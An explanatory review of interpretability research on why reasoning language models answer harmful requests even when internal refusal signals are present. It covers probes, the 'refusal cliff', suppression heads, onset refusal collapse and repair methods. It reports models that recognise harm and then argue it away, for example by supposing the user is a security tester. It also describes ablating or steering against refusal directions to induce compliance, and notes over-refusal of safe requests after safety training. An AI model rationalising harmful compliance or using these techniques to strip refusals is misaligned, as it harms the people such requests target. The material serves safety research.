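# Why a language model's internal refusal loses to compliance: race, inhibition and readout explanations

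## How refusal works in a language model, and the question of why it fails

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into a chat assistant by training it further on conversations, and part of that training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon, usually with a stock phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Trained models still sometimes comply with such requests, meaning that they give the content the user asked for. In some of these cases, neither the model's text nor its internal activity shows any sign that it registered the harm. In others, the internal activity predicts a refusal until shortly before the model complies, and why this happens is an open question.

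### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (around thirty in the small open models that most refusal research uses). A layer does not overwrite the vector that comes in. It computes an update and adds it, so each token position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, set out the two additions that make up a layer, here in simplified notation:

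x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head gives a weight to every earlier position and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current position's stream. For example, a head might carry information about the word "poison" from the middle of a question to its last token. The MLP, a small network, then transforms each position separately.

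After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that after a harmful request "Sorry" has a logit of 2, "Sure" has a logit of 1 and everything else scores far lower. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 73% and "Sure" 27%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, would refuse every time, while random sampling would open with "Sure" in about a quarter of runs. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Because the same request can end in refusal or compliance, researchers report a harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Many papers call this the attack success rate.

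Chat software also inserts template tokens, which are fixed tokens that mark where a user turn, the reasoning or the answer begins or ends. They have no subject matter, but the model still computes activations at their positions, and the last of them comes immediately before the first word of the answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations just before the answer as the model's "decision state", and much of the research on refusal measures activations at or near that point.

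In an ordinary chat model, the first generated token is already part of the answer, so the choice between refusing and complying falls at the boundary between prompt and response. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought between two template tokens, then answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that the choice could fall before the reasoning, anywhere within it, or at the switch to the answer. They sampled five reasoning texts per prompt and five answers per reasoning text. In all four models they studied, outcomes varied much less among answers that shared a reasoning text than among all the answers to a prompt, so the reasoning text partly determines whether the model refuses.

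### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. The one that Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used for refusal has the form

P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector at some token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on 256 examples and it classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. Its output is one example of a refusal signal, meaning any internal measurement that predicts refusal.

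A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. One could probably train a probe to read the length of a prompt from the same vector, but that wouldn't mean length decides whether the model refuses. It can also be unclear which information a probe has found. Yin and colleagues took their refusals from harmful requests and their ordinary answers from everyday conversations, so a classifier that detected only harmful subject matter could also have done well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with probes that predict whether a model's factual answer will be correct, which need to be compared with a baseline that uses only features of the prompt. With identical data and code, a probe on one model appeared to show substantial self-knowledge, while a probe on another added nothing to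 the baseline.

The logit lens takes the residual stream from a middle layer and converts it into logits as if no further layers followed, which gives the model's next-token guess at that depth. A model asked for the capital of Australia might favour "Sydney" at a middle layer and "Canberra" at the final one. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) reports this pattern for questions with a tempting wrong answer in the mid-sized model OLMo-2 13B. The much smaller GPT-2 preferred the tempting answer throughout, while the very large Llama-3.1 405B preferred the correct answer throughout. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies a refined version, the tuned lens, to open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and reports that the probability of a refusal built up gradually from layer to layer. The lens has the same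 limit as the probe because it also only reads the model's internal state.

With the other two tools, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Ablation removes or scales down one internal component. Yin and colleagues, for example, set the output of selected attention heads to zero and found that the model gave fewer harmful answers, which is evidence that those heads had been working against refusal. They caution that ablation can damage unrelated abilities, because one activation vector carries information about many tasks, and that language models can partly compensate for a missing component.

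Steering instead adds a direction r in activation space, replacing h with h + αr, where α sets the dose. When Arditi, Obeso and colleagues added a refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a model refused to list the health benefits of yoga. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested on eight models whether any sufficiently large push would cause refusals. Adding each model's own refusal-related direction to harmless text raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points, with a smaller effect at half the dose, while random directions of the same size raised it by at most 2 points.

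### The refusal direction and its complications

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones. Removing that direction at every layer and token made chat models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later work supports the basic effect but finds more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for directions that steadily increase refusal as more of the direction is added, and that remove refusal when ablated without disrupting answers to harmless requests. They found several that work independently of one another, and cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction has these properties.

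Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including requests too vague to answer and requests beyond a model's abilities. Cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. Steering along any of the 11 still had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. They conclude that the differences between directions mainly affect how the model refuses and hardly affect whether it does. A probe could easily detect these differences even though they have little bearing on the decision to refuse. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report compatible findings in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, which compares safety refusals with "I don't know" refusals. The two types share a direction, and features specific to each appear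 mainly in the upper layers.

Reasoning models fit the 2024 account less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating the direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced performance on benign reasoning tasks by 5 to 30%. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of activations and written reasoning in one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. Steering against refusal produced compliance in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When they turned the steering off but kept that new reasoning, compliance was 48%. In this model, at least, the written reasoning carries part of the refusal and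 can partly restore it after an intervention on the activations.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after the refusal is gone.

### Noting the danger and answering anyway

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a case in which a user asks a small reasoning model, s1.1-7B, to outline a strategy for stealing customers' credit card information from a shop. In its reasoning, the model identifies the request as problematic. It then supposes that the user may be a security professional testing defences, although nothing in the prompt suggests this, and answers. Across a range of open models, the reasoning noted the harm in more than 85% of such cases. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether such requests were safe,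 the models labelled them unsafe 95 to 99% of the time.

The explanation depends partly on whether the internal refusal signal weakened during the reasoning. Yong and Bach followed another harmful request through s1.1-7B's reasoning sentence by sentence and found that, as the excuses accumulated, the activations shifted towards compliance and the model's measured perception of harm weakened. Steering the model to raise that perception could restore refusals. In cases like this, there may be little refusal signal left by the time the answer starts. Yin and colleagues report a case that is harder to explain. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, their probe's refusal score stayed high throughout the reasoning and dropped only at the closing template tokens, which they call the refusal cliff, and the models then answered.

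Both patterns differ from a failure to recognise harm, where there is no refusal to override. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tried to measure the proportions on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests. A safety classifier judged the answers, and a second language model judged whether the reasoning had explicitly identified a risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, the model had recognised the harm in its reasoning and then overridden that judgement; for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. In more than half of these cases, the model decided to add a warning and answer anyway. Yong and Bach found a lower share, 20 to 60% of harmful answers, but they used plainly worded requests and counted only answers whose reasoning contained a sentence arguing the refusal away. Both counts are based on what the models wrote,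 which may not match what a probe would find in the activations.

Three explanations are on offer for a refusal signal that is present and does not prevail:

- Race: tendencies to refuse and to comply build up side by side, and the model answers because compliance reaches the point of commitment first.
- Inhibition: refusal has to cancel an answer that is already under way, and it fails because the cancelling process starts late, is too weak or never starts, or because something else in the model suppresses it.
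- Readout: the refusal signal sits in the activations, but the steps that choose the output tokens do not draw on it.

The race and inhibition explanations borrow from experimental psychology. Accumulator models treat a choice as a race in which noisy evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold. Stop-signal models describe how people cancel a movement they have begun to prepare. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted either kind of model to refusal in a language model, so applying them to refusal is still a proposal.

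Some recent work comes close. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes failed refusal as a disorder of behavioural control, in which activity shifts from monitoring, evaluation and negation towards planning and carrying out a procedure. It uses the vocabulary of inhibition to describe patterns of activity, but does not estimate how fast a stopping process runs. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) looks more like a race. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over repeated passes, and tracks the probability of refusal words against that of compliance words such as "sure" at each pass. Its method locks in a refusal word once refusal has passed a threshold and leads compliance by a set margin. However, the threshold and margin are settings in a safety method, whereas a fitted accumulator model would have to estimate them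 from the language model's behaviour. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) does fit a boundary between two competing signals, but for models that give in to social pressure over a factual answer. The boundary has no time course, and it classified about 73% of the responses correctly in Llama-3.1-8B.

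## The fall in the refusal signal at the end of reasoning

The refusal cliff is the drop in the score of Yin and colleagues' probe at the closing template tokens. Yin and colleagues concluded from this drop in October 2025 that poorly aligned reasoning models often recognise a harmful request and intend to refuse it, but that other parts of the model then suppress this intention. If so, these models already have most of what they need to refuse, and the failure happens within a few formatting tokens. The evidence that the score falls is good, but it is less clear that the score measured an intention to refuse before it fell.

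### The rise, the plateau and the drop

Yin and colleagues studied ten open reasoning models. Three were small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning texts of its large R1 model. Two RealSafe-R1 models had extra safety training. The other five were QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes 4. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged whether each answer was harmful. Harmful compliance rates varied widely between models. Many of the detailed results concern two of the DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (here R1-Llama-8B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (here R1-Qwen-7B).

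The probe's refusal score is σ(w·h + b), where h is a token's activation vector. To train it, Yin and colleagues fed each model sequences consisting of a user's prompt, the reasoning and the closing template tokens, and took h from the last layer at the final token. They counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" appeared among its first 32 tokens. The refusals came from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and the non-refusals from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. Yin and colleagues balanced the two classes, kept a fifth of the data for validation and trained for five passes over the rest. They report that the probe did well on both the validation examples and JailbreakBench, a separate set of requests.

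They then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, rescaling positions from 0 to 100 because reasoning texts differ in length. In the poorly aligned models, the score climbed gradually, levelled off, and dropped abruptly over the last few tokens. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family. In Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did relatively well on the safety tests, the score dropped little or not at all, and in such models it sometimes rose as the reasoning ended.

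The drop was also much larger in deeper layers. This might mean that these layers contribute most to the model's shift towards answering. However, the paper does not specify whether each layer had its own probe. If the last-layer probe was used for every layer, it would probably fit the shallow layers badly, and that alone could make the drop look smaller there.

### What the score measures before it falls

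In the training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every ordinary answer followed a harmless one. The probe could therefore have reached its accuracy of over 95% by detecting harmful subject matter, or just the vocabulary typical of AdvBench. The paper gives 256 as both the number of examples and the batch size. If both figures are right, training updated the probe's weights only five times, which is enough to learn the broadest difference between the two sets but leaves little chance to learn anything finer.

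A probe's high accuracy isn't enough to establish which difference between the classes it has found. *Harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested harmfulness probes on versions of a model saved at different stages of training. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored about 0.9 or more even on versions from near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The post suggests that a few telltale words were probably enough to distinguish harmful from harmless examples.

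A probe that detects harmfulness may not be detecting refusal, since Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), identify a separate direction for each. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than R1-Llama-8B. Of the three directions it identifies, the refusal direction separated the examples best, but steering along it made the model deliberate endlessly, so the direction that best predicts an outcome may still be a poor way to control it. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly, although strong steering damaged the model's abilities.

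These doubts don't apply equally to every part of the cliff. The probe was trained on the final template token, where it gives a low score to harmful requests that the model is about to answer. If it had learned only to detect harmful subject matter, it should still give them a high score there, as long as the model still represents the harm at that point. The low score therefore suggests that the probe tracks the coming answer at that token, as it learned to do.

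The plateau is harder to interpret because the probe was not trained on the positions it covers. A token halfway through a sentence about stolen credit cards produces a very different activation from a closing tag, and the learned values of w and b suit only the closing tag. In the middle of the reasoning, the probe might respond mainly to the discussion of harm. The drop would then mark the point where the score starts to reflect the answer instead of the topic, and the model may never have intended to refuse. Yin and colleagues do not test this alternative. The comparison with better-aligned models does not exclude it either. Those models also recognise harm, so their scores would be high during the reasoning, and the scores should stay high at the end because the models are about to refuse.

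Yin and colleagues answer a related objection, that the closing tokens might lower the score whatever the request. They point out that harmless prompts end with the same template and show no cliff. But they plot the harmless prompts only as an average line, without figures, and the scores may have had no room to fall. The probe was trained to give harmless conversations a low score, so their scores are probably near zero throughout.

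Suppose the closing tokens reduce w·h + b by 4 for every prompt. A harmful prompt that starts at 2 ends at −2, so its refusal score drops sharply from 0.88 to 0.12. A harmless prompt that starts at −4 ends at −8, so its score goes from 0.018 to 0.0003. On a graph that runs from 0 to 1, only the harmful prompt's score would appear to fall. Plotting w·h + b itself for both kinds of prompt would show whether it also falls for harmless ones.

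*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse in the refusal signal earlier in the text, at the first token the model generates. It uses projections on refusal directions, which can take any value and so don't have this floor. On harmless prompts, the projection also dropped noticeably around that token in R1-Llama-8B, but it stayed comparatively stable in R1-Qwen-7B. A refusal signal can therefore fall at a boundary in the text even when there is nothing to refuse, at least in R1-Llama-8B, which Yin and colleagues also studied.

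### An independent look at the plateau

A cleaner test would compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, since both groups are harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, come close to this. They generated one response per prompt, sorted the responses by outcome, separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and compared the last-layer activations at 100 evenly spaced positions in the reasoning. Their measure was

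J = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / S

where μ_R and μ_C are the average activations for refused and answered requests, and S is the total variance within the two groups. A high J means that the groups are far apart relative to their spread.

In all four of their main models, which include Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, J was high at the first reasoning token, low through the middle and high again at the end. Five other models, including R1-Llama-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. The low stretch covers much of the region where Yin and colleagues found their plateau. If the plateau measured an intention to refuse, requests the model later refuses should stand out clearly from those it later answers. The low J fits better with a plateau that mostly reflects recognised harm, which both groups share.

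It is not conclusive, though. In the middle of the reasoning, different texts discuss different things, so the activations vary a lot. This increases S and lowers J even if a consistent refusal signal is present. A probe trained separately at each position might still find that signal. The measure also stops at the end of the reasoning text, before the closing template tokens, so it does not track the cliff. Ri and colleagues describe the cliff and their own results as complementary.

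Yamaguchi and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the closing tokens decide the outcome. On requests that R1-Llama-8B refused after some reasoning texts and complied with after others, the first few sentences of reasoning largely determined whether it refused. If the same model shows a cliff on requests like these, the refusal signal would drop long after the outcome could be predicted from the text. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. The requests studied were a selected minority, so the result may not apply to the requests used to calculate the average cliff.

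Evidence on larger models is limited. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 also shows the valley, and the GPT-OSS-120B case study supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, but neither result is a measurement of a drop at the closing tokens. Ri and colleagues list their reliance on moderately sized open models as a limitation and caution against assuming that scale alone fixes safety failures.

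### Cutting the reasoning short

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning contributes to the drop. They cut the reasoning text off early, inserted the closing tokens themselves and made the models answer at once. The drop shrank, and the models refused more often. They conclude that the reasoning is vital to the drop. The increase in refusals is useful evidence because it is a change in behaviour and does not depend on what the probe detects.

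Ri and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. They cut each reasoning text to a fraction of its natural length and sampled answers. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning generally complied less often with harmful prompts when their reasoning was shorter, as Yin and colleagues had found. GPT-OSS-20B, however, gave fewer harmful answers when it reasoned for longer. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

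In the three models that became safer with shorter reasoning, refusals of harmless prompts also tended to rise. Cutting the reasoning short therefore seems to make these models more inclined to refuse in general. This is a weaker finding than the release of a suppressed refusal, which should mainly affect harmful requests. Yin and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless prompts in their version of the experiment, so the same may have happened there.

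There is also opposing evidence for R1-Llama-8B. In the steering experiments of *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang and colleagues found that deleting the reasoning made it easier to push the model into compliance, and concluded that the reasoning reinforces refusal. Much of the difference is probably because they used requests that the model normally refuses, so its reasoning was likely to contain grounds for refusing. When a model is heading for compliance, its reasoning is more likely to contain plans and excuses, and cutting it short removes some of them.

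If so, the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. That would be hard to reconcile with a simple race explanation, in which shorter reasoning helps refusal because compliance has less time to build up. An experiment could separate length from content by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral text of the same length. The model should go back to complying if only length matters, but the extra refusals should remain if the content of the deleted sentences mattered.

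### The attention heads behind the drop

The closing template tokens are almost the same in every reasoning text, so they can't explain why the refusal score falls for some requests and not for others. The difference has to come from earlier text, which affects these positions through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for individual attention heads that bring information to the closing tokens and lower the score.

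They scored one head at a time. At the position of the cliff, they took the head's output, passed it through the layer's output matrix and set the contributions of all the other heads in that layer to zero. This gives Δh, the update that the head alone would add to the residual stream. They then applied the probe without its final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1:

s = w·Δh + b

Since b is the same for every head, the ranking depends only on w·Δh, which is how far the head's update points along the probe's direction. Most heads had little effect, but a small number, scattered across the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads.

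This method measures only what a head adds directly. Suppose a head in layer 15 copies the phrase "security professional" to a closing tag, and an MLP in layer 20 uses that information to push the model towards compliance. The head would score near b, like a head that did nothing, even though the push depended on it. Uncertainty about the probe also affects the ranking, but less than it affects the plateau, because the method scores heads at the closing tokens.

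The stronger evidence comes from removing the heads. Yin and colleagues multiplied the output of each selected head by a factor γ, where 0 removes the head and a value above 1 amplifies it. They then rescaled the result to keep its size stable, because large changes can make the text collapse. With γ at 0, they tried cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10% for how many heads to count as suppression heads. The wording is slightly unclear, but if the percentages refer to all of a model's heads, 3% of R1-Llama-8B's 1,024 heads is about 31.

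Removing 3% of heads brought harmful compliance below 10%. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token on JailbreakBench. Yin and colleagues did not test how removing 10% affected behaviour, because they generated answers only with 1% and 3% of heads removed, to avoid the collapse that removing many heads can cause.

This is the best evidence in the paper that some components work against refusal, because changing the model internally changed its answers. It is weaker evidence about where they do so, because the ablation formula, as written, scales a head's output at every token in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The model may have refused more often because the ablation changed its reasoning, with no special role for the closing tokens. Removing the heads only at the closing tokens, while keeping the original reasoning text fixed, would test this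 directly.

Yin and colleagues count every answer that the classifier does not label harmful as a refusal, so an ablated model that rambled or missed the point would look safer. They say that they did not analyse ambiguous answers or fake refusals. They also do not describe comparing their ablation with removing 3% of heads at random, or checking how often the ablated models refused harmless requests, so it is hard to know how specific the effect is.

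They acknowledge that ablation in general can damage unrelated abilities and trigger self-repair by the remaining components, and they write that some readers may rightly remain unconvinced. Self-repair would probably make an ablation understate what a head normally does, and could hide a head that matters but has a good substitute. They also left the MLPs largely unexplored, so the heads may be only part of the mechanism.

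Later work has done less to fill these gaps than it has for shortened reasoning. Ri and colleagues discuss the cliff but do not repeat the head ablation. The ablation result also does not show whether the heads inhibit refusal in the psychological sense or just carry information that favours an answer.

### Repair with 700 selected examples

Yin and colleagues turned the cliff into a way of choosing training data, which they call Cliff-as-a-Judge. For each example they computed a misalignment score,

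MS = I − I′

where I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end, after any drop. A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 gets 0.7, while one that stays at 0.9 gets 0. They reasoned that the examples with the largest drops should be the most useful, since the model already recognises the harm and needs only to learn to act on it. From 40,000 examples in the WildJailbreak training set, they picked the 700 with the highest scores and fine-tuned the two small DeepSeek models on them.

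The table gives harmful compliance rates for this method and three alternatives: training on everything, choosing examples by keyword rules, and choosing them with Llama Guard.

| Training examples | Number | JailbreakBench, R1-Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, R1-Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, R1-Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
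| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples removed most of the harmful compliance, though the full set did somewhat better in every column. They also reduced general ability less than the full set did. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, R1-Llama-8B fell from 42.7% to 41.7% with the selected examples and to 40.7% with the full set. R1-Qwen-7B fell from 45.4% to 44.7% and 42.9%, respectively.

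The small number of examples needed fits the claim that these models already have much of the ability to refuse. It is weaker evidence that the cliff identifies the right examples, because the comparison does not include 700 examples chosen at random. Results with STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 safety-reasoning examples chosen without reference to a cliff, suggest that random or unrelated choices might do well too. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on STAR-1 reduced harmful compliance on AdvBench from 35.0% to 0.0% in R1-Llama-8B and from 50.3% to 0.0% in R1-Qwen-7B.

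Those gains came with more errors on XSTest, which includes safe requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The error rate rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in R1-Llama-8B and from 13.2% to 41.6% in R1-Qwen-7B. MMLU-Pro does not measure such errors. Ri and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1. Harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. Yin and colleagues tested their repaired models on harmful requests and general ability, but they do not report refusal rates for harmless requests or whether the drop at the closing tokens became smaller after training. The 700 examples may therefore have made the models refuse more readily in general without reducing that drop.

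## Earlier points at which refusal is won or lost

According to the refusal cliff account, the outcome is decided in the last few tokens before the answer, but two other studies place that point much earlier. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues report that the refusal signal collapses at the first token of the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues find that the first sentence often determines the outcome in R1-Llama-8B. Both papers cover R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, the models used for many of the detailed results on the cliff, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

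### A collapse at the first token

Yang and colleagues compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, which refuse harmful requests more reliably. They first built a refusal direction for each layer of the chat model. They rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with nearly the same wording, and used the pairs to find the attention heads that most affect whether the model opens with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I'm sorry". Ablating those heads changed each layer's update, and the layer's refusal direction, v, points opposite to that change.

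The refusal signal at token t is the average projection over all L layers:

S(t) = (1/L) Σ h(l,t)·v(l)

These directions also work in the reasoning models. On JailbreakBench, steering R1-Llama-8B along them reduced harmful compliance from 45% to 21%, and steering against them raised it to 75%. In R1-Qwen-7B, steering along them reduced compliance from 59% to 27%, and steering against them raised it to 87%.

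On harmful prompts, the two kinds of model had partly similar projections while reading the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's projection stayed high and the reasoning model's fell sharply. Yang and colleagues call this onset refusal collapse, and measure it with a normalised gap:

R = (G(0) − G(−1)) / M

G is the chat model's projection minus the reasoning model's, at the first generated token (0) or the token before it (−1). M is the average absolute size of the four projections. Suppose both projections start at 2, then the chat model's stays at 2 and the reasoning model's drops to 0. G grows from 0 to 2 and M is 1.5, so R is 2/1.5, or 133%. The maximum possible R is 400%.

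Across 100 harmful prompts per pair, R averaged 189% for R1-Llama-8B, 20% for R1-Qwen-7B and 100% for R1-Qwen-14B. The size of the collapse doesn't match how unsafe the models are, since R1-Qwen-7B has the smallest collapse but complies with more harmful requests than R1-Llama-8B. However, three pairs are too few to establish a relationship, and the R1-Qwen-7B pair is imperfect because DeepSeek built that model from a mathematics version of Qwen, not the general chat model used in the comparison.

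A larger problem is that the models write different words at this position. A chat model that refuses usually starts with "I", while the reasoning models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright". Since the directions come from heads that favour "I" over "Sure", part of the gap may reflect only the choice of opening word. One could check this by making the chat model start with "Okay" and measuring its projection again.

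The opening word barely predicts whether the model will refuse. Yang and colleagues sorted responses to harmful requests by whether the model eventually refused, and applied the logit lens to both groups. In both, the deep layers made "Okay" and "Alright" more likely and refusal words less likely. In one example from the final layer, "Okay" had a probability of 55% and "Alright" 45%, leaving almost nothing for other words. R1-Llama-8B's projection also drops on harmless requests, so the collapse is not specific to harmful ones.

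Yang and colleagues also estimated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the choice of "Okay" over "Sorry". In the reasoning models, the strongest instruction or formatting token (such as "Write" or a line break) contributed over three times as much as the strongest harmful word. In the chat models, which preferred "Sorry", the ratio was about two. Yang and colleagues conclude that the instruction to produce something drives the choice of opening word and overrides the signs of harm. However, the reasoning models' ratio was 3.28 for requests they refused and 3.50 for requests they answered, so it hardly separates the two outcomes.

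The activation at the first token predicts the final outcome much better than the word does. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the last-layer activation at that token and predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 in their four main models. A classifier that saw only the word did little or no better than chance. They also trained probes at 20 positions in the prompt, and the outcome was hard to predict until the last few positions, where predictability rose sharply. The projection can therefore collapse at a token whose activation still carries a lot of information about whether the model will refuse.

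### Changing the first token

The best evidence that the start of the reasoning matters comes from interventions. Yang and colleagues forced the models to begin their reasoning with a safety-related phrase of one to eight tokens. The shortest was the single word "Safety", and the longest was the sentence that *SAFEPATH* (2025) trains models to open with, "Let's think about safety first." In another condition, they added the refusal direction to the activations at the first token only, and a small network set how much to add based on the expected gap between the chat model and the reasoning model.

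They later trained a soft token, a learned vector that takes the place of a word. They started from the vector for "Safety" and trained only this token on 1,000 examples, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They tested one token at the start of the response and a separately trained one at the front of the prompt. The table gives harmful compliance rates on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

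| Intervention | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| "Safety" as the first token | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| Eight-token safety phrase | 10.5% | 24.6% |
| Refusal direction at the first token | 7.4% | 15.0% |
| Learned token, start of response | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Learned token, front of prompt | 41.9% | 64.9% |

A single word removed most of the harmful compliance, and longer phrases did not consistently remove more. In an accumulator model, the word might act as a starting bias that gives refusal a head start. But the result also fits other explanations, because the word stays in the text and the model can attend to it at every later step. The refusal direction tests the first token slightly more cleanly because it adds no word to the text, but it also changes the reasoning that follows.

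The comparison includes no neutral word, so it does not rule out that any unusual opening in place of "Okay" would disturb the habit of complying, whether or not it concerns safety. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, provide some evidence that the content of the phrase matters, at least in models that take both images and text. They inserted short phrases into unsafe reasoning and scored the next step with a separate safety model. "Wait, think again" left the score below their safety threshold, while "Wait, think safely" raised it above.

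These interventions also caused more mistakes on safe requests. The eight-token phrase raised the error rate on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4% for R1-Llama-8B and from 13.2% to 38.0% for R1-Qwen-7B. The learned token raised it less for R1-Llama-8B, to 11.6%, but about as much for R1-Qwen-7B, to 37.2%. Some of the gain in safety therefore probably comes from a general shift towards refusal, as with shortened reasoning and fine-tuning on STAR-1.

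The learned token's position made a surprisingly large difference. At the front of the prompt, it left both models slightly or considerably worse than with no intervention, despite the same training data and settings. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the start of the response is critical. But they compared only two positions, and a token at the front has to influence the answer across the whole request, while a token at the end sits right next to the first word of reasoning. The test shows that the end works much better than the front, but it can't show that a token halfway through the reasoning would fail.

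### Resampling the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues used a method that doesn't depend on any internal signal. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and added 500 borderline ones for the first part of the analysis. Each prompt had five reasoning texts, with five answers for each text. Another language model scored these 25 answers from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance).

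They compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the standard deviation of the five scores that share a reasoning text, averaged over the texts. In their toy example, a prompt has two reasoning texts. Every answer after the first text scores 0 and every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each text but 0.5 over all answers, so the choice of reasoning text accounts for all of the variation.

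| Model | Mean score | Spread for a prompt | Spread for one reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages probably overstate the effect of the reasoning. Suppose 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1. The overall spread is 0.20, but the average spread within a text is only 0.08, because four of the texts have a spread of 0 and the fifth has a spread of 0.40. This drop would occur even if the reasoning made no difference.

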